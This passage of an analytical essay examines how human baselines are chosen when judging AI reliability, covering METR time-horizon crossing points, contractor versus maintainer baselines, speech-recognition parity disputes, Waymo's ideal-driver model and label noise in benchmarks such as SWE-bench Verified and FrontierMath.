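The analysis doesn't rely on the 95% row. Its own measure is the length at which the human and AI curves cross, which follows from their slopes and intercepts. If the AI's curve has intercept α and slope β, and the human curve has αₕ and βₕ, the two success rates are equal at a length H where

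α + β log₂ H = αₕ + βₕ log₂ H

Collecting the terms in H gives

H = 2^((αₕ − α)/(β − βₕ))

For GPT-5, the exponent is (2.55 − 4.1)/(−0.58 + 0.39), or about 8.2, which gives 286 minutes. The analysis's unrounded parameters give 269 minutes, which is the 4.5-hour crossing described earlier.

For tasks that take 4.5 hours, the curves for GPT-5 and the contractors both predict a success rate of about 36%. They are equally reliable at that length, but both fail nearly two-thirds of the time.

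The formula also becomes unstable when the slopes are similar, because its denominator is then close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a slope of −0.40, against about −0.39 for the baseliners, and its crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The crossing point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released the same month, was 440 minutes. According to the analysis, not much should be read into the larger number, since both curves predict success rates close to zero at such lengths.

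To see how much depends on the quality of the baseline, the analysis then assumes that well-paid people would do better on long tasks. Raising their chance of success on a 16-hour task from the measured curve's 22% to 50%, with the one-minute success rate unchanged, flattens the human slope to about −0.26. Opus 4.5's crossing point drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. With the same AI results, Opus 4.5 is ahead of people at every practical task length under the measured baseline, but only on tasks shorter than about 36 minutes under the untested assumption about human motivation.

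### Newer measurements

The analysis used the original fits for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, both 2025 models. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. On March 3, METR corrected an error that had made all its curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The latest entry in METR's log is from May 8, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview.

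Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 4.9 hours at 50% success and 49 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 has horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes. Each model's slope and intercept can be calculated from these two points. Opus 4.5's slope is about −0.54, steeper than the −0.40 of the original fit.

| AI results | Crossing with the measured baseline (22% at 16 hours) | If people reach 50% at 16 hours | If people reach 80% at 16 hours |
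|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original fit | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Opus 4.5, October 2026 values | about 100 hours | 1.6 hours | 21 minutes |
| Opus 4.6, October 2026 values | longer than any real task | 7.4 hours | 25 minutes |

The first two entries in the top row come from *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. The others are rough calculations from rounded figures, and all of them reuse the old human curve, which METR's correction might also have steepened. With the newer values, Opus 4.5's absurd result shrinks to about 100 hours, but Opus 4.6's result is absurd because its slope of −0.41 is again close to the human slope. The choice of column affects the results more than the choice of row. Opus 4.6 is ahead of people on tasks of any length, tasks of up to a working day, or only tasks of up to 25 minutes, depending on how well people would do on long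 tasks if they had reason to persist.

Even the stronger baselines in the table are the wrong test for high reliability. They change the slope of the human curve but still assume that people fail 7% of one-minute tasks. Flattening a curve that passes through 93% at one minute lowers it for shorter tasks, so the task length at which people succeed 95% of the time falls from 30 seconds to about 21. Lowering the assumed failure rate on one-minute tasks has a much larger effect. If careful people failed only 2% of them and the original slope held, they would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of over five minutes, which is longer than GPT-5's four minutes and about level with Opus 4.6's five.

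There is some reason to expect an improvement of this size. METR's March analysis mentions research in which people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, though METR had not examined the figure closely. Looking up a fact in a minute is harder than a trivial task, so 2% is plausible, but still a guess. Whether AI matches careful people at 95% may therefore depend on how often careful people fail tasks that take a few minutes, which METR's baselines were not designed to measure.

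### The dispute over human-relative horizons

Despite the weak data, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* prefers the crossing point to METR's fixed 50% and 80% lines as a guide to human-level AI. Its objection to fixed lines is starkest for month-long tasks, where METR's human curve gives people a success rate of about 3%. (The 3% matches a month of 24-hour days. For METR's month of 167 working hours the curve gives about 7%, which supports the same point.)

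Readers tend to find such low human success rates implausible, because people do finish projects that last a month. According to the analysis, however, a task can be long either because it has many routine steps or because it is hard. METR's longer tasks are also harder, and if that trend continued, a month-long task might resemble proving a difficult theorem more than building an ordinary piece of software. One commenter had asked what a 50% chance of completing a year-long task would mean, and whether someone with those odds would still fail if given ten years. More time would usually bring success on routine work, but even ten years might not be enough to prove a difficult theorem.

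AI systems' crossing points had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. The analysis extrapolates this growth along a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and forecasts that AI systems would exceed the measured human baseline at every task length by September 2, 2026. If humans are assumed to succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, the date moves to December 28, 2026, and if they are assumed to succeed on 80%, it moves to April 16, 2027. The author defends using a poor baseline because a much stronger one delays the result by only a few months.

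That defence depends on the forecast's assumption that AI slopes will keep flattening towards the human slope, and commenters questioned this trend. One commenter listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for successive OpenAI models. Flatter curves have larger ratios, but the commenter found that the ratio varied between about 3.5 and 6.8 with no consistent direction. The author answered that the slope trend for OpenAI's models was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only when Opus 4.5 was added.

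The same commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's curve was flat because of surprising failures on easy tasks, not strength on hard ones. METR's March analysis shows that this can happen. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit a few failures on short tasks. In the crossing formula, failing more easy tasks can likewise move an AI's crossing point further out. A measure that behaves this way is poor for judging reliability, where failures on easy tasks matter most.

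METR also found that its predictions on unseen tasks were best when it gave every AI system the same slope. This suggests that many of the differences between fitted slopes are noise, and the point where two fitted curves cross depends heavily on their slopes. The case against fixed thresholds still holds despite these objections, but comparing success rates on the same tasks would be more trustworthy than relying on the crossing point. The author reached a similar view after the Opus 4.5 result and wrote that accurate projections would need better human baselines.

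### The baseline also sets the length of the tasks

METR's baseliners also affect AI time horizons through their working times, which define how long each task is. If METR used times from careful people who took 1.5 times as long on every task, every AI horizon would become 1.5 times as long with no change in the AI. A study that measures a human ceiling therefore has to report whether its task lengths come from careful or hurried people.

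METR's estimates of task length depend on how it combines human completion times and whom it hires to do the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of successful attempts, and its January note estimates that using the arithmetic mean would raise average lengths by about 25%. METR adds that lengths would also rise if it treated a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. Hiring top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would reduce the estimated lengths.

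*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes a related criticism. Baseliners could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and most attempts effectively ended after eight hours. If only the people who finish within eight hours count, a task that takes people anywhere from one to ten hours appears almost as long as one that takes them anywhere from one to 100.

METR used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without usable baselines, and the contributor trusted these even less. METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. But when the contributor dropped all the estimated tasks and repeated METR's calculation, the long-run trend hardly changed. Errors in task length affect a trend that runs from seconds to hours much less than they affect a claim about one system at one success rate. METR later calculated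 that 80% of individual baseline times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

The data are thin partly because baselining is expensive. In a reply to the contributor, one of the paper's authors said that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. That was reasonable for estimating a growth rate, but it leaves far too little data for very high success rates. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

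### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing METR's contractors with people who already knew the work. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or change) from one of METR's code repositories. The staff who maintain that code had resolved these issues as part of their jobs. Contractors then attempted some of the same issues, and maintainers graded the results as they would any proposed change.

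| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Grade of the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often did not know the repository's tools and techniques and had to learn them during the task. A grade of 1.0 meant that the maintainer could accept the work as it stood, 0.75 that it was acceptable despite small faults, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first. One of the four attempts fell short of acceptable work, but four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate.

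The AI systems performed roughly as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, and worse than the curves predicted from the maintainers' times. For example, Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. None of about 30 runs by three AI models completed it. A five-minute task would count as very easy, but systems of that period often failed tasks that took people an hour and a half.

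## Choosing whose performance the ceiling stands for

The ceiling for a task depends on who attempts it, as METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests. Researchers can test a representative sample of adults, typical experts, the best of several experts, or a team whose members review each other's work. They can also model an ideal worker who never loses concentration, as some safety tests for driverless cars do. Each standard supports a different claim about AI, and at success rates above 95%, the choice of standard can determine whether an AI counts as more reliable than people.

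### The general public or people who do the work

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults, to cover the full range of human ability. It would rate a system by the percentage of the sample it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

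This approach suits claims about people in general, but most adults cannot do any given kind of skilled work. If a hundred randomly chosen adults tried to repair a bank's payment software, nearly all would fail however careful they were, so their success rate would not show how reliable an engineer is.

Percentiles also become unstable near the top of the scale. Suppose everyone in a sample attempts 100 tasks, with a 97% chance of success on each. By luck alone, about 5% will get every task right and about 3% will score 93 or lower. An AI with the same chance of success could rank near the top or bottom of the sample.

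A broad sample makes more sense for tasks that need no training, such as the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people on candidate puzzles for the second version of the benchmark. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance, so a panel of engineers would probably have done about as well as the public. Individuals still differed considerably in speed and accuracy.

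The natural standard for skilled work is the typical careful expert. Researchers should decide who qualifies before they see any scores, because dropping people who did badly would raise the ceiling artificially. They can select people on the quality of their past work, as long as that work is separate from the test.

Researchers also have to decide what "typical" means. Suppose five engineers, told to be careful, succeed on 99, 98, 97, 96 and 80 of 100 tasks. The median is 97, but the mean is 94 because one engineer accounts for 20 of the 30 failures. An AI that succeeds on 95 tasks is less reliable than the median engineer, but an employer who now assigns work to the five at random would see fewer failures by using the AI. The median is better for claims about a typical expert, and the mean is better for predicting what happens if an AI takes over the whole group's work. At high success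 rates, a few unreliable people can cause most of the failures, so researchers should publish each person's result as well as the average.

### The best of several people

Under this standard, a task counts as solved if any one of the people solves it. That is solvability, which, as explained earlier, can be far higher than each person's own success rate. If three people attempt a task independently and each has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

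1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 93.6%

Achieving 93.6% reliability from those three attempts requires a way to tell which answer is right. A benchmark has an answer key, but an employer with three conflicting repairs does not. If the employer accepts a repair only when at least two of the three engineers agree on it, the employer gets a correct repair 64.8% of the time. Tests would help the employer choose, but only to the extent that they can distinguish sound repairs from faulty ones.

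The 93.6% figure also holds only if every task is equally hard. If each person has a 90% chance of succeeding on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, the average is still 60%, but at least one of three people succeeds on only about 83% of tasks. The average success rate and the number of people are not enough to calculate solvability.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tested the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark. They scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. The combined score of 100% therefore only slightly overstates what one person could do alone.

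*H-ARC* (2024) tested people recruited online on the public tasks from the first version of ARC. About ten people attempted each task, with three tries each, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The paper notes that this figure would probably rise with a thousand people per task or unlimited tries. Because it depends on the number of people and tries, it is better treated as evidence that the tasks are solvable, as the paper does, than as the score to expect from any one person.

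Every task in the second version was solved by at least two people, because Chollet and colleagues kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved some part of it within their first two attempts. Across all the candidates, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. For the final tasks, the paper reports success in 75% of attempts when results are grouped by task, and in 66% of attempts at individual test grids. An AI that solved 85% of the tasks would beat the average test-taker by a wide margin, but it would look worse than people if compared with a headline claim that humans can solve 100%.

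None of these averages is a human ceiling either. Participants had 90 minutes, earned $5 for each task they solved on top of a flat payment, and could leave a hard task for an easier one. The researchers counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so some of the failures may be tasks that people glanced at and skipped.

"The best of several" can also mean the person with the highest overall score. One person did achieve that score, but luck inflates it. If five experts each have a 95% chance of success on every task and attempt 100 tasks, the best score among them will average about 97.4%. In a footnote, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers requiring AI to match the sample maximum and notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. To estimate the best expert's reliability, researchers can pick that person using one set of tasks and measure their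 success rate on another.

### Two human error rates for the same phone calls

In speech recognition, two groups chose different human standards for the same test and reached opposite verdicts. The test used recorded telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and the CallHome collection, in which friends and relatives talk to each other. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, the number of words wrongly added, left out or replaced, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

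*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) set out to measure the error rate of professionals "going about their normal everyday business". A commercial vendor transcribed audio for Microsoft every week, with one person writing each transcript and a second listening to the audio to correct it. The researchers added the test calls to one week's work without comment. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the paper announced that the system had reached human parity.

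An IBM group doubted the human figures, partly because an older, widely quoted estimate was 4%. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had another vendor select three transcribers for the quality of their past work and familiarize them with the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked each transcript, spending up to two more hours per hour of audio. The group used the best of the three checked results as the human level.

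| Standard or system | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ordinary vendor process | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average before the check | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| The same three, average after the check | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| The best of the three after the check | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The two averages are calculated from the individual results. On Switchboard, IBM's system is more accurate than the average selected transcriber working alone, but less accurate than the average when a colleague has checked the work. Microsoft's system beats only the ordinary vendor process, by 0.1 percentage points, or about 20 words in 21,400. On CallHome, both systems are more than two percentage points worse than even the unchecked average.

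Stolcke and Droppo (2017), writing from Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, compared Microsoft's procedure with IBM's. They acknowledged that Microsoft had never tried to find the highest accuracy people can reach and that IBM had made a much more thorough effort. They also pointed out that IBM chose its best transcriber by error rate on the test itself. With only three people and a fairly long test, luck probably contributed little to the 5.1% error rate, but that figure still represents the best of three transcribers, not a typical one.

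Besides care and selection, the difference also partly reflects how much of each call the transcribers heard. Microsoft gave its transcribers short clips from one side of a call, because its system worked that way. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, which would have helped them most with the unfamiliar names and casual speech of CallHome. The two human error rates differ by 4.5 points on CallHome and 0.8 on Switchboard, so context may have mattered more than effort.

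Stolcke and Droppo also observed that human accuracy could be improved by adding transcribers or letting them confer, and asked "where to draw the line on human effort". Accuracy may keep improving slightly with every person added, so there is no technical cutoff, but the purpose of the comparison can determine where to stop. Microsoft's procedure tests whether a machine could replace the transcription that companies ordinarily buy, and its claim of parity was reasonable for that purpose. IBM's procedure is closer to a human ceiling, and by that standard neither system had reached human level.

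*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, by Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), changed the verdict again. They hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts and also revised the scoring rules. These changes lowered a newer IBM system's error rate from 4.6% to 2.3%, while two commercial human transcription services had error rates of 4.8% and 4.3%. Faria and colleagues call the machine's result superhuman, but the system had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into utterances, and most of the speakers also appear in its training data. The human figures again measure ordinary professional work, from services that charge $1.25 and $2.75 per minute of audio. Faria and colleagues did not repeat IBM's more careful procedure with the corrected references.

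### What a second person adds

Much high-stakes work passes through a reviewer before anyone relies on it, so a team may be the right standard. Its success rate depends on how often the reviewer misses the same errors as the author. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much. Let e be the author's chance of making an error. The reviewer is bound to miss a share d of these errors, perhaps because both people read the instructions in the same wrong way, and misses the others at random with probability m. The chance that an error remains after review is

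e × (d + (1 − d)m)

The table uses e = 5% and m = 10%. Its last column adds a second reviewer who always misses the same errors as the first.

| Share of errors the reviewer is bound to miss | Errors left after one review | Errors left after two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One in seven | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Half | 2.75% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If errors were independent, one review would raise a 95% success rate to 99.5%. If the reviewer is bound to miss half of the errors, one review raises it only to 97.25%, and a second reviewer adds only about a quarter of a point. To reach 99% with one review, the share of errors the reviewer is bound to miss must be below one in nine.

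Few studies have measured this share for skilled work. In the visual search experiments described earlier, people who saw the same display twice repeated their misses often enough to give an average d of 0.2 or 0.3. In the model, those values would leave errors in 1.4–1.9% of the work. Two people may well repeat each other's misses less often than one person repeats their own.

The results from IBM's transcribers are more discouraging. The senior transcriber's check lowered their Switchboard error rates by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, removing only 4–9% of the errors. On CallHome it removed 1–10%. If the reviewer's random miss rate is 10%, d would have to be about 0.9 or higher to explain reductions this small.

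Some of the remaining "errors" were probably mistakes in the reference transcripts, which no reviewer could have fixed. Later corrections to the references and the scoring lowered the error rate of IBM's newer system by about two percentage points. Even if the same problems accounted for two points of each transcriber's Switchboard error rate, the check removed at most about one in seven of the other errors. The reviewer also had far less time than the transcribers, which may partly explain why the check removed so few. These results don't show whether the reviewer missed errors because the check was rushed or because both people heard the same wrong word.

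One of the errors shows that people working separately can get the same word wrong. The name "Bentsy" occurs repeatedly in one of the CallHome recordings. Microsoft's vendor wrote "bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber wrote "benji" ten times, which the senior transcriber's check did not correct. A more attentive reviewer would probably have made a similar mistake, but a friend of the speakers would have known the name.

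Difficult material can also make errors coincide when people share no particular misunderstanding. Stolcke and Droppo found that speakers whom Microsoft's system transcribed badly also tended to give human transcribers trouble, with correlations of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. To see the effect on a team, suppose two people each do every task from scratch, and each errs on 5% of tasks overall. If all tasks were equally hard, both would err on 0.25% of them (0.05²). If instead one task in ten is hard, with an error rate of 41%, and the rest have an error rate of 1%, each person still errs on 5% overall, but both err on about 1.7%. In general, the rate at which both err is

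(average error rate)² + (variance of the error rate across tasks)

so it depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread. The two people in this example never communicate and have no common habits, yet a second attempt fails on about a third of the tasks that defeated the first.

Researchers who want a team ceiling should score the work after a real review, because multiplying two individual error rates would usually understate the team's error rate. If the second person attempts the task before seeing the first person's answer, researchers can also see which tasks both people get wrong. A reviewer with different knowledge, such as a maintainer who checks a contractor's repair, is likely to catch more errors than another contractor with the same training.

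### The ideal driver

Regulators of driverless cars have had to say which human driver a machine should match. Average crash rates are a poor standard for safety because they include crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. TechSpot raises this objection to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison of Waymo's driverless taxis with average drivers. Waymo reports that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, but this does not establish that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

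Vehicle regulation uses a higher standard, the "competent and careful" driver. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, requires systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help to limit risk at least as well as such a driver could. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the regulation translates this phrase into two mathematical models of driver performance, one based on reaction time. The models set the benchmark in three types of traffic scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that the method assumes specific parameters for these scenarios without further consideration.

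Waymo built a more elaborate model, called NIEON, for its own tests. The name stands for a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict", meaning someone sober and awake who watches the road ahead throughout the emergency. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe this driver in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* as one who "does not exist in the human population", since everyone looks away at times.

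The model has two parts. The first predicts how quickly the driver responds, and Waymo fitted it to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. It measures response time from the moment another road user does something surprising, and predicts a faster response when the surprise develops quickly. The second part simulates the braking and steering that follow. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) argues that earlier laboratory studies, which had people react to a sound or a brake light, tend to overestimate response times in fast-developing emergencies and underestimate them in slow ones. Scanlon and colleagues make a related criticism of the fixed response times in UN Regulation 157.

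Scanlon and colleagues compared the model with Waymo's system in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of these simulations, another road user's surprising action forced an emergency response. Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 simulations is weak evidence that the two perform differently, but the injury risk was lower with Waymo's system in every simulation.

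The comparison covers only the last moments before a possible crash. The model of a human driver and Waymo's system both began each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen, so the results do not show whether a careful person would have avoided the danger by slowing down earlier. Waymo also chose the model's settings. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), changing one parameter of the response-time formula is much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a stricter setting for emergencies involving pedestrians or cyclists than for those involving other vehicles.

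The model has one advantage over any attentive driver. For each emergency, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome, so the model is again scored on the best of several attempts. A real driver must pick one maneuver without knowing how it will end. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and give it as one reason not to require Waymo's system to beat the model in every variation of every scenario. They require the system to do at least as well as the model within groups of similar scenarios.

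A model of this kind is useful because serious failures are rare. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate of one police-reported collision per half-million miles of driving in the United States, and most of those collisions injure nobody. Testers would need to log an enormous number of miles to compare rates of serious injury, whereas a model gives them a result for every simulated emergency. Kusano and colleagues describe a draft international standard that lets a developer either set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or require the system to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent.

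An ideal worker would be much harder to define in other occupations. Suppose four of a hundred careful engineers fail the bug fix, three because they ran the wrong version of their tests and one because they misread the bug report. If researchers decide that an ideal engineer has no lapses of attention, they could remove the first three failures and set the standard at 99%. If they also count the misreading as a lapse, the standard becomes 100%. METR faced this problem when it attributed many of its contractors' failures to boredom, pay and poor matching. Removing those failures would raise the human standard by an amount that depends on how METR classified each one.

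Removing one cause of lapses probably would not bring people up to the ideal either. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who were not using their phones were more likely to do something else that distracted them, so giving up phones would prevent fewer crashes than a simple comparison suggests. It may be sensible to hold a machine to an ideal standard, but that standard is not a measurement of people and can be higher than anything they achieve.

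### Where driving law stands in 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, with an imagined driver as the benchmark. UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver. A January draft quoted in The Japan News' *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026) required systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" when they share the road with other traffic, but set no strict numerical targets for manufacturers.

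Without such targets, much depends on the evidence that manufacturers present. According to an official report on a March meeting, available from the regulation database GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely largely on the manufacturer's safety management system, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once it is on the road. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to match a competent and careful driver while modelling that driver with different reaction times.

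The rules consist of two instruments. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries that recognize each other's approvals can accept a vehicle without repeating the tests. The other is a global technical regulation, which each participating country must implement through its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Reports from June give different dates for when the rules enter into force. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they were expected to do so in about a month, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

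### Matching the standard to the claim

The human standard should be the success rate of the person or arrangement named in the claim. If the claim is that an AI could replace an engineer whose work nobody reviews, the standard is the success rate of one careful engineer. If a colleague reviews every repair before release, as at the payments company described earlier, the standard is the success rate of reviewed repairs.

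| Claim about the AI | Human standard | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| It can do tasks that people can do | Solvability | Share of tasks that at least one person solved, with the number of people and tries |
| It is as reliable as people in general | Representative sample | The spread of individual success rates |
| It is as reliable as a careful professional | Typical careful expert | Median and mean success rate, with one submission per person per task |
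| It is as reliable as the best professionals | An expert chosen in advance | That expert's success rate on new tasks |
| It can replace work that someone reviews | Team | Success rate after review, and who reviewed what |
| It avoids every error that ideal care would prevent | Model of an ideal worker | The model's assumptions, and results when they change |

The typical careful expert is the best default for most claims about whether AI is at human level in high-reliability work. This standard describes real people and does not rise just because researchers tested more of them. It also fits the 95% and 99% charts, which concern one system working alone. A team's result is a useful addition when people in the occupation normally have their work reviewed. Solvability should be reported only as a check that the tasks are possible.

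Researchers do not have to choose one standard if they keep each person's results from before and after review. The IBM group published these figures for all three transcribers, so a reader can compare a machine with the average or best transcriber, before or after a colleague's check. Microsoft published a single figure for each set of calls, so a reader can compare a machine only with its vendor's usual process.

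## Making the tasks and answer keys accurate enough

Label noise limits how high a measured ceiling can be, because even a careful expert fails a task if correct work is marked wrong. When people succeed 99% of the time, faulty tasks can cause most of the recorded failures.

### How much noise a ceiling can tolerate

Suppose correct work is marked wrong on a share n of the tasks, so nobody passes them. A person or AI with a success rate of s on the sound tasks then scores s(1 − n) overall. If careful engineers succeed on 99% of sound tasks and an AI on 97%, the AI fails three times as often. If 2% of all tasks are faulty, they score 97.0% and 95.1%, and the AI appears to fail only about 1.7 times as often.

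| Tasks that reject correct work | Engineers' score | AI's score | AI's failures relative to engineers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 times |
| 0.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 2.3 times |
| 2% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 1.3 times |

If 2% of tasks are faulty, they account for two-thirds of the engineers' recorded failures. The apparent ratio stays at 2.5 or more only if no more than about one task in 300 is faulty.

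Researchers have to find and repair the faulty tasks, because estimating how many are faulty and adjusting the scores isn't precise enough. If they know only that between 1% and 3% of the tasks are faulty, the engineers' 97.0% could mean a true success rate of anywhere from 98% to 100%. That range is too wide to show whether the AI fails more often than the engineers do.

METR gives an extreme example in its January note. If faulty tasks cause a suite to saturate at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model will be zero, because no model succeeds 99% of the time at any task length. A 99% horizon for careful people would be zero for the same reason. METR therefore wants label noise far below 1% before anyone tries to measure such a horizon.

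Tests can also accept faulty repairs. If they accept a fifth of them, the engineers' failure rate appears to be 0.8% instead of 1%, and the AI's appears to be 2.4% instead of 3%. The AI still fails three times as often, but both look more reliable than they are. The ratio also changes if the tests catch a larger share of one side's mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, a project that added tests to the coding benchmark SWE-bench and exposed incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted.

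### What audits have found

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests that the maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The AI receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its solution passes hidden tests written for the maintainers' own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and selected 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

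That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, only a particular implementation could pass the tests. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One set of tests covered three bugs when the task described only one.

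OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken, while human engineers classed 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

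FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch planned to release new scores after a full human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

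| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automated filter | 200 or 249 broken tasks, or about 30% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42% |

Faulty tasks are overrepresented among those a strong model fails, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People had relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong original labels.

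OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Their tests probably don't reject much correct work, since o3 passed them consistently, but some may accept incomplete work.

An audit therefore needs to include a sample of tasks that nothing has flagged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) included such a sample when testing a statistical method for finding bad labels. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Even 3% is three times the failure rate of an expert who succeeds 99% of the time.

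Automated checks can miss many labeling errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit in which people reviewed the labels in a benchmark of scanned documents. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages, while an automated method had estimated an error rate of 2–6%. The method relied on a model trained on the same labels, so the model had learned the mistakes as if they were correct. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

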